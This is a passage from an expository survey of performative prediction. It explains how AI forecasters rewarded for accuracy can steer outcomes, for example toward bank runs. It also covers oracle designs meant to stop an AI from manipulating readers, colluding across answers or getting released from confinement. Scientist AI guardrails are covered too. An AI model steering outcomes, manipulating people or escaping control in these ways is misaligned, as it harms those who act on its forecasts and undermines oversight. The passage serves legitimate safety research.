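Where experiments are impractical, analysts can have the model predict what would happen if nobody intervened, rather than what will happen, and judge it by that standard. A hospital's model would estimate a patient's chance of returning if they received no follow-up care. Successful care would no longer make the forecast wrong, and retraining would not lead the model to rate patients as safe because doctors had protected them.

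Outcomes without treatment can be observed only in untreated patients, who are rarely typical. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses methods from causal inference that adjust for this, using hospital readmission as its example. One common method is to weight the untreated patients. Suppose 100 patients have the same high score, doctors give follow-up care to 80 of them, and 12 of the other 20 return to hospital. If the 20 are otherwise like the 80, each can be counted as five patients, so an estimated 60 of the 100 would have returned without care.

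The method needs no experiment and denies nobody treatment. However, it assumes that the records contain every reason for doctors' treatment decisions that also affects the outcome. If doctors left the 20 untreated because they looked well, and nobody recorded this, 60 is too low. Analysts cannot tell from the records whether this happened. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* adds that it is often impossible to measure how a score changes what doctors do, which limits how far causal modelling can replace a holdout when analysts update a model.

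The other assumption is that some patients at every level of risk go untreated, and it fails as staff defer more to the system. If doctors leave 20 patients in 100 untreated, each of the 20 is weighted to represent five patients. If they leave only one untreated, that patient represents all 100, so a single unusual case can decide the estimate. If they leave none untreated, as with the two alarms, there is nobody to weight. The comparison depends on staff disagreeing with the system, and the opacity loop removes that disagreement. An organisation that wants to rely on this method has to start while its staff still overrule the system fairly often, and record why they do.

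*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* also considers how quickly monitoring produces an answer. One can treat monitoring as repeated validation, periodically checking whether a model is as accurate as it was at the start, or as a way to limit how long people are exposed to a faulty model. The second aim favours the fastest method, even if its assumptions are less likely to hold. A holdout that would take three years to collect enough events may protect fewer patients than a weighted estimate available next month.

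For an event that is both rare and irreversible, all three remedies lack enough data. A holdout would have to permit the event, there are too few cases for noise to be useful, and weighting needs people who faced the danger without protection. Forecasters can still model the mechanism, as engineers do for a dam, and test parts of the model on harmless or reversible events, such as small leaks. How far those tests support a forecast of collapse depends on whether small leaks and collapses have the same causes. An overseer would have to determine that from knowledge of dams, because it can't be determined from the alarm's own record.

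## The view that a predictor rewarded for accuracy will learn to steer

Some AI safety researchers argue that rewarding a system for accuracy gives it a reason to influence the world, even if it only answers questions and its designers gave it no other goal. If its answers affect events, it can score well either by describing events correctly or by steering them towards its answers. Researchers have proved that this incentive exists. In small simulations, some training methods produce systems that act on it and others do not. Whether an advanced AI system would act on it, and how much harm would follow, is conjecture.

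Much of the debate concerns the imaginary machine in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the researcher Abram Demski. The machine's makers train it only to reduce prediction error, and people act on its answers. A related forum post imagines an office where Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks a prediction system what she will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone does not settle which one the system should give. If training favours the future that is easier to predict in detail, that preference will determine whether Alice denounces Bob or supports him.

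### Why an honest forecast can score worse

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is strictly proper if reporting the true probability always gives a better expected score than any other report. Squared error and the logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models are both strictly proper. However, most of the theory assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of that assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

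If p is the forecast and R is the probability of the event once people have reacted to it, the expected squared error is

R(1 − R) + (p − R)²

The first part measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest when R is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The second part is the squared gap between the forecast p and the true probability R. When R is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the second part, so it does best by reporting R honestly. If R depends on p, the forecaster may do better by accepting a small gap to make the event more predictable.

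For the invented lender, with R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 0% leads to a default rate of 5%. Its expected squared error is 0.05, of which 0.0475 comes from the remaining uncertainty and 0.0025 from the gap between the forecast and the default rate. The false forecast scores much better, and in this case it also halves the defaults.

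Steering towards predictability can just as easily do harm. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds two others and gives the expected squared error of each.

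| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Squared error does not distinguish between an honest forecast that a bank will probably survive and one that it will probably fail. Of all possible forecasts, announcing that a run is certain scores best, and doing so causes a run about 95% of the time.

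Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem altogether. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 100%, say 40%, there is a response function for which 40% is the only honest forecast but some dishonest forecast scores better. The proof starts from a world in which the event's probability always equals the forecast. Every forecast is honest there, and some score better than 40% because they make the outcome more predictable. Now suppose each probability moves a tenth of the way back towards 40%. Only 40% is still honest, but the scores hardly change. Under squared error, a forecast of 0% leads to a 4% chance of the event and an expected error of 0.04, while the honest forecast has an expected error of 0.24.

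The theorem shows only that such a response function exists, so real ones might not cause this problem. A second theorem makes that less likely. If a smooth response function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is both honest and short of certainty is zero. But the error may be small. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast differs from the event's resulting probability by at most the steepness of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. If a one-point change in the forecast moves that probability by at most a tenth of a point, the forecast is off by at most five points.

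Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear response functions. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. That error is substantial, but it was measured on random functions, not on a real audience.

Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, if there is a known limit on how steeply outcomes respond to the forecast. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a small error near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.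 Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

### Which training methods act on the incentive

These theorems concern an expert who knows how people will react and picks the forecast with the best expected score. Most machine-learning systems learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in the model's parameters would have changed its error on a set of data, treating the outcomes as fixed. In the lender example, gradient descent moves the forecast from 5% up towards 10%, even though moving it down to 0% would lower the error after deployment.

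Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind, including repeated retraining, lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. If more than one forecast is self-consistent, which one emerges depends on accidents such as the starting point. These procedures remove the incentive to choose between futures, but they do not guarantee a good future. In the bank example, repeated correction moves a forecast that starts at 55% down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% up to 90%.

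The argument based on the Alice and Bob example was later withdrawn by its author for a similar reason. Suppose the system randomly forecasts "denounce" 70% of the time and "support" 30% of the time, and whichever it forecasts comes true. The new data then contain the two outcomes in the same proportions. Training leaves those proportions unchanged, apart from chance drift, even if support is easier to predict in detail.

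The proportions do shift if one forecast fulfils itself more reliably than the other. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019). A learner models event A as happening on a fixed share of occasions and B on the rest. It estimates the shares from experience and forecasts A or B at random in those proportions. Forecasting B always produces B, while forecasting A produces A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If half the forecasts are B, then 50.5% of the outcomes are B. The learner therefore raises its estimate and forecasts B more often, which produces more B. Kosoy sketched a proof that it ends up forecasting only B.

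The learner in this example never compares the accuracy of the two forecasts and has no model of their effects. It drifts toward B because each failure of A adds to the evidence for B, and B never fails. The proof describes where the learner ends up, but getting there may take a very long time. If the learner re-estimates the shares from its latest large batch of outcomes, the share of A halves about every 69 batches. If it gives all its past experience equal weight, as in Kosoy's version, its experience must grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ for the expected share of A to halve, so it would show almost no drift in practice.

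A training process can also select directly for steering. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built two small tests in which a learner can improve its future results by changing the data it will face. In the first test, the learner forecasts two random numbers each round, each with a mean of zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts zero for both has an expected squared error of 2 per round. One that always forecasts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error there but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

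In the second test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current round, so it should always defect. Persistent cooperation shows that it is giving up points now to gain more later.

Ordinary training almost never produced steering in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners in large populations often steered, even though the reward was the same. Gradient descent does not reinforce a forecast for making the next round easier, but selection favors such forecasts indirectly, because learners that have made their own task easier score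 better and are more likely to be copied.

Selection was not the only cause of cooperation. Even without a population to select from, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. When a learner usually cooperates, most of its rounds follow a round in which it cooperated, so it credits its current move with a reward that its previous move produced.

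As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's investments benefit the next one to use that copy. This reduced steering to near the level of ordinary training in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent selection.

It failed in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender. Showing an article to a user increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically all one type of user. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than the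 others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

Krueger and colleagues wrote the users' suggestibility into the simulation, so it can't show how much real readers change. They tested whether a different training method, with the same measure of success, could make the simulated users change more, and found that it could. A company that runs several versions of a model on live users and keeps the best performer applies a similar kind of selection, even if it trained each version by ordinary gradient descent.

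Later work has extended the concern to language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which cites Krueger and colleagues, deals with models trained to win users' approval. Such a model has an incentive to influence the people who judge it. The problem is related but different, because the model is rewarded for pleasing users rather than for forecasting correctly.

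### Whether a predictor needs a model of itself

John_Maxwell's post, on which Kosoy commented, argues that a predictor will not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. It describes today's learning algorithms as "dualists" that look for patterns in facts about themselves as they would in any other data. A Predict-O-Matic might learn from its data that a machine of that name exists and is usually right, without treating that machine as itself. Someone would have to build in the extra step of looking for a forecast that stays true once announced. A stock analyst takes this step when she checks whether her column will move the price and looks for a claim that would still be true after publication. A plain predictor only maps input data to a forecast, and those data do not include the forecast it is about to make.

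Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, replied that training favours simple models. A predictor that learns enough about itself to model its own behaviour would hold the same information twice, once in the part that makes predictions and once in its model of the world. A simpler model would use the same part for both, and would thereby identify itself with the machine it is modelling. John_Maxwell answered that a program does not automatically know how it works, just as having a brain does not teach people how neurons work. Neither offered an experiment, and they did not reach agreement.

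Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, made a stronger argument, based on how the system is trained. If the training set is complete before training starts, the system's forecasts cannot affect the outcomes that determine its score, and Finnveden agreed that a dualist predictor is then likely. If the system forecasts the real future and its makers train it on what happens next, a model that finds self-fulfilling forecasts will score better, and training may select it. John_Maxwell said that this sounded like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and that he had meant a different design. Finnveden replied with a practical worry that engineers could set up the system he described while believing that they were doing ordinary supervised learning. Even then, as the two went on to discuss, a gradient that treats each outcome as fixed would not reward the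 model for influencing it.

Demski described how a self-fulfilling forecast can arise without any search for one. Suppose someone often asks the Predict-O-Matic what he will do next and tends to follow the answer when he can. His behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the system learns the regularity, and its next answers are easier for him to follow. His behaviour and the forecasts eventually settle into a pattern.

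In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell conceded that a lack of self-awareness is not enough, and described three ways in which a predictor could still arrive at self-consistent forecasts:

- It believes that some predictor, perhaps a different one, is always right. It drafts a story of the future that includes that predictor's forecast, notices that the forecast would change events, and revises the story until the two agree.
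- It simulates a predictor that simulates a predictor, and so on, until the innermost simulation runs out of computing power. Each layer then works out what would follow from the forecast of the layer below, and so moves a step closer to a self-consistent forecast.
- Its operators keep asking the same question and give it the latest news each time, including its own previous answer. The lender's forecast would climb towards 10% in this way without any retraining.

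All three depend on particular details of how the system reasons, and John_Maxwell wrote in a later comment on the first that it was not certain to happen. They also establish less than the theorem about scoring rules, because in each the system happens to reach a forecast that agrees with its own effects, but nothing makes it prefer the most predictable future. The result may still be a bank run, since the system can reach a bad self-consistent forecast as easily as a good one.

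### Forecasts by advanced models

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss the design that John_Maxwell defended and argue that it leaves the question open. They consider a future language model that understands the world well and has learned only from historical data. Its forecasts never influenced that data, so training never rewarded it for taking their influence into account. Training never penalised it for doing so either, because the data contain no case in which its forecast should have changed the outcome but didn't. The text it learned from includes many examples of people reasoning about how predictions affect events, and the model could apply the same reasoning to its own answer when someone asks it about the future.

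In one example, investors ask a model for the price of a stock in a year's time. If the model takes into account that the investors will trade on its answer, it may settle on a forecast of decline that comes true because it causes a sell-off. Each investor who hears the forecast is right to sell, so together they cause the decline they foresaw, even though all of them would have preferred the price to rise.

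More generally, Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model that looks for the forecast most likely to come true has an incentive to push the world towards stable and predictable states. They note that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones. Human review offers some protection, because people would refuse to carry out a plan with an obviously terrible forecast. But it would also favour forecasts that merely look good to the reviewers, who may be poor judges of a complicated and distant future.

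This argument depends on the premise that the model picks forecasts for their expected accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that models will generally do this, but they consider it plausible, and dangerous if it happens. The theorem about scoring rules supports the inference from this premise to distorted forecasts, but not the premise itself. The tests by Krueger and colleagues don't support the premise either, because their learners repeatedly had the chance to steer during training, whereas a model trained only on historical data would have to work out that opportunity for itself when first used. One remedy that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to ask for forecasts of a world in which nobody reads the answer, which is part of the attempt to keep prediction separate from goals.

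### Making forecasters compete

Another remedy keeps the reward for accuracy but cancels the gain from steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) introduces the problem with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, and 90% of these patients die. A forecast just above 70% would reduce deaths to 20%, but its expected squared error would be about 0.41.

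One improvement is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each treatment decision, and let the doctors choose. The forecaster can no longer gain by shading a single number to stay under a threshold, but it can still influence the choice. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09 without extra care, when 90% of patients die, and 0.16 with it, when 20% die, because the outcome with extra care is less certain. A forecaster can therefore improve its score by claiming that 95% would die with the extra care. The doctors withhold it, 90% die as forecast, and nobody can check the false claim because no patient received the extra care. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that this problem is unavoidable with a single forecaster. If the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, a decision-maker who always picks the option that looks best cannot count on getting the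 best one.

Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each for being more accurate than the others. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. If both give the same forecasts and one steers the doctors towards a more predictable outcome, both become more accurate by the same amount, so neither score rises.

Besides removing the reward for steering, the solution has to give forecasters a reason to expose false claims. Suppose both forecasters say that 95% of patients would die with the extra care. They tie, and each scores zero. Then one of them switches to the honest figure of 20%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the doctors go by the more favourable forecast for each option, so they give the care and 20% die. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.16 and its rival's is about 0.72, so it wins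 by 0.56. The shared lie is unstable because either forecaster can improve its score by abandoning it. An over-optimistic claim is also unstable, because the doctors act on it and a rival that gave the honest forecast for the same option scores better.

Hudson proved that the decision-maker takes the option it would choose if it knew the truth whenever the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its forecasts alone. He also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can guarantee this result. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

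The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user chose an action based on the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the training signal pass through the effect of a forecast on the user's choice, which rewards steering directly. Models trained this way without zero-sum training became the most accurate about whichever action the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results levelled off early. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all the actions and the user's results both kept improving.

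A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Hudson generated two slightly different forecasts from the same model and made them compete. Competition reduced the manipulation faster and further than just removing the reward for it, perhaps because the more accurate forecast gains when the user takes the action they disagree about.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work, although the competition between two differing forecasts suggests that small disagreements do no harm. Two copies of one model might also share a mistake, and then neither would know enough to gain by correcting it. The basic scheme also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the user does not take. If the intensive-care unit always gives the extra care, a forecaster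 is not penalized for a moderately wrong forecast of what would happen without it, and the unit would still lack reliable evidence of how much the care helps. Hudson shows that choosing at random among acceptable actions, a limited version of the experiments that statisticians recommend, restores the incentive for those actions.

Conditional forecasting also needs a decision-maker who can list the options and choose between them. A hospital, for example, can ask what would happen with and without a treatment. But when a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run, thousands of depositors react separately, and the forecasts would have to cover what all of them might do.

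## The view that prediction can be kept separate from goals

Hudson's competing forecasters are still rewarded based on what happens after people hear their forecasts. Other researchers want to prevent a system's effects on the world from influencing its reward or training. Their work began with oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. The designs below let people act on the answers, but try to ensure that the system either gains nothing from its influence or cannot choose how to use it.

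### An oracle that earns points only for unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it gives whatever answer earns it the most reward, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement, after which it could collect the maximum reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would always give that answer. Its operators could remove the motive by ending each episode before anyone reads the answer, but then the oracle would have no reason to answer correctly either.

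Their counterfactual oracle keeps a reason to be accurate because its operators occasionally hide an answer from everyone, including themselves. Suppose they ask about a company's profit next year, and hide one answer in a hundred. An episode runs as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer, say 6, to a sealed file.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer.
3. If the device spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read the 6.
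4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a private copy, waits for the year's profit and rewards the oracle according to how close the 6 was. Then the episode ends.

The reward can be written as

R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the actual profit, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers. It does best by forecasting the profit in a world where nobody reads the forecast. The forecast cannot affect the profit in that world, so the scoring rule again rewards honesty. However, the argument requires an automatic scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate.

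*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference with causal diagrams. When an oracle is scored on real outcomes, arrows run from its answer to the state of the world and from there to its reward. In the diagram for the counterfactual oracle, the reward depends on a second copy of the world that the answer does not affect.

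Erasures, like the holdouts that statisticians recommend, supply the missing evidence. If the hypothetical lender erased some forecasts and made those loans at the flat rate, the oracle would learn to forecast 5% rather than 10%. Comparing that 5% with the default rate on ordinary loans would show how many defaults the pricing causes.

The practical requirements are similar too. With one erasure per hundred questions, collecting a thousand training examples takes about 100,000 questions. The operators also have to let the erased cases run their course. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

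*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids real erasures by simulating them in the oracle's planning model. People always see the answer, but the oracle computes which answer would score best in a world where the screen stays blank. It must therefore predict what people do when the screen is blank, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would. This might work for a trader who asks about one share at a time, but it would not help the lender, which has never made a loan without a forecast for that borrower.

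### An answer about the wrong world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network. If nobody read the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the public read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the public read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, but not on forecasts that the public read.

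Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different situation from the reader's. A reader cannot simply correct the answer either, because publishing 7.8 instead of 6 would raise the profit to 8.88, and further corrections would lead to 10.5, the self-consistent forecast.

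How serious this problem is depends on what the forecast is for. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk without treatment, so a forecast that assumes no treatment is the right one. An investor estimating next year's profit needs a forecast that accounts for the effect of its own publication, which the counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for providing. The oracle gives an undistorted baseline, but the user also needs the response function to predict what will happen once the forecast is published.

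The baseline also depends on what people do after an erasure. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

People read every answer from Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, but it can only pick from a short list. The operators check beforehand that nothing on the list could lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no".

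Each reward must depend only on the current answer, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers. Using several oracles creates the same risk. Suppose the operators consider messages of up to five bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. They might ask each of two oracles for half the answer. If they cannot check the first half before they hear the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit from the release.

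A short list limits what the oracle can say, but even a one-word answer can have a large effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions whose best answer remains the best after people hear it. The worst questions are ones where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, so that the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". In the newspaper example, an oracle limited to "run" and "no run" could still start a bank run by answering "run".

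### A predictor trained on fixed data

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a more general system, the Scientist AI. Several of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, work at LawZero, an AI safety organisation. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. This probability is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating a prior (a starting set of beliefs) on a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest because it depends only on the prior, the range of models and the data. An honest answer can still be wrong, for instance because there is too little data.

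Before training, software rewrites every record as either a direct observation or a claim that somebody made. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the product is safe. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the writers' aims. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues do not build the Predictor from an existing language model.

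The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. This rules out training on users' approval and choosing between saved versions of the model by their error after release. The second practice is close to the selection that produced steering in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. The results of past answers may enter a later dataset as ordinary observations, but only for a new training run.

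Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the requirement, based on swapping futures that are equally likely under the prior. Training must not favour one of these futures over another. In a simplified form of their example, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. If the Predictor announces a chance of moving right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A Predictor could use this to steer the counter to +10, by forecasting a probable move right when the counter is below +10 and a probable move left when it is above. Mirroring these forecasts would steer it to −10. A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically cannot steer the counter to either point.

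The system could still steer the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some targets. Bengio and colleagues also require this symmetry only of the training process, because the random errors of an untrained network already break it.

### How the system decides what to release

The Predictor has to answer questions about the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an intervention, a change made to the world from outside. In the lender's case, the question would be "What share of borrowers will default if we release a forecast of 5% and act on it?", and the correct answer is 7.5%. The hypothetical release changes the Predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past, and its hypothetical results are not used to train the Predictor.

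A separate program, the Scaffold, uses such estimates to decide what to release. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The right-hand side is the Predictor's probability for statement y in context x, if the Scaffold releases q. This is the self-consistency condition that Grunberg and Modigliani studied in 1954, and the lender's solution is again 10%. If no solution exists, the Scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest to meeting the condition. If there are several, the Scaffold still chooses between futures, but it does so by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the least predicted harm. For the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, that rule gives 10%.

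Training on questions about interventions also gives the Predictor a defined task when its own answer changes the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues found that models trained only on historical data have no defined task in that case.

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold runs a check called the Guardrail. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The Guardrail compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it does not. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it.

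Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, so the Guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41 and passes, although the increase is ten times as large in percentage points. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter about rare harms than about harms that are already likely.

### What the safety bound states

Training involves chance, so different runs can produce different Predictors, and some of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the Guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable limit, compared with never answering. They use the ideal posterior's probabilities to measure the increase. Their theorem is that at every step of training

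probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- R_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. Imagine all the Predictors that random starting settings could produce, sorted into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. Some share of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share.
- C_bad measures how much training can make matters worse. Training moves Predictors towards bands with lower loss, but it may also favour some Predictors over others in the same band. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous share of a band can become.

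If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 100%, which rules out nothing. The proof is short because the overall probability is an average over the bands, and no band's share can exceed the product of the two numbers. It is difficult to show that both numbers are small.

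The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 risky turns with each user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A single habit, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 had that habit, one in 100 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that dangerous Predictors could be common if models can vary widely in ways that produce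 harmful errors without raising the loss much. They answer it partly by requiring that training give real weight to safety questions, so that such errors raise the loss.

The argument for a limit on C_bad relies on consequence-invariant training. Since no training signal pushes towards dangerous Predictors, training could favour them only by accident. That makes a large C_bad less likely, but it does not limit how strongly training could accidentally favour them. A harmful habit might accompany something that training does favour, such as a simple way of estimating risk. The theorem assumes the limit on C_bad without deriving it.

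Nobody can compute either number directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but a failed search would not confirm it. Sampling is especially hard in the low-loss bands, which matter most, because randomly initialised networks almost never forecast well.

The safety case has two further conditions. First, the ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the Guardrail over a whole series of answers. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects add up, every answer stays below the threshold of 0.5, but together they raise the probability from one in a million to about 2%. Second, the dataset must contain enough information about the danger. Otherwise the Predictor and the ideal posterior both miss it, and the Predictor still counts as safe under the theorem.

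Bengio and colleagues present requirements for a system, not a finished algorithm. For example, they specify what the software that rewrites the data must achieve, but not how to build it. They exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, and agents built on top of the Predictor. Their argument addresses only the danger that a predictor acquires hidden aims in training. Removing every reward for steering responds directly to that danger and does not rely on the bound, but the claim that nothing else in training could produce such aims depends on the two unmeasured numbers.

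### Reporting a set of forecasts

When several forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each would come true if issued, Bengio and colleagues let an audited rule choose between them. Heitzig wants to eliminate the choice because he worries that a capable system able to pick among such forecasts could learn to pick the future it prefers. He does not object to an oracle's influence, because people consult an oracle to learn something and act on it.

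In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10%, 80%, or 90% would make the chance of success match it, but the 80% forecast is unstable. If people repeatedly corrected a slightly lower forecast, it would drift down to 10%, and a slightly higher one would drift up to 90%. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance is 40%.

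Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of one. Requiring the set to contain the actual chance, once people have heard the set, is not enough to determine what the oracle reports. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet that requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose. The range from 0% to 100% also meets it but gives the founder no information.

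He therefore asks for more:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

C is the reported set, C′ is any subset of it, and f(C′) is the chance of success if readers treat C′ as the whole answer. For the equation to hold, every such chance must lie in C, and every number in C must be the chance that results from some subset. The empty subset stands for no answer, which gives the baseline chance of 40%, so every acceptable set contains 40%.

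The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest acceptable set exists. It applies because enlarging a set can only add to the possible reactions, never remove any. In the founder's case, one can build the set up from nothing, using Heitzig's formula for how people react:

1. With no answer, the chance is 40%, so 40% goes into the set.
2. Announcing 40% leads to 31%, which goes in too.
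3. Announcing 31% alone leads to 23%, and announcing 31% and 40% together leads to 27%. Both go in.
4. Further rounds add more numbers, down to 10%.

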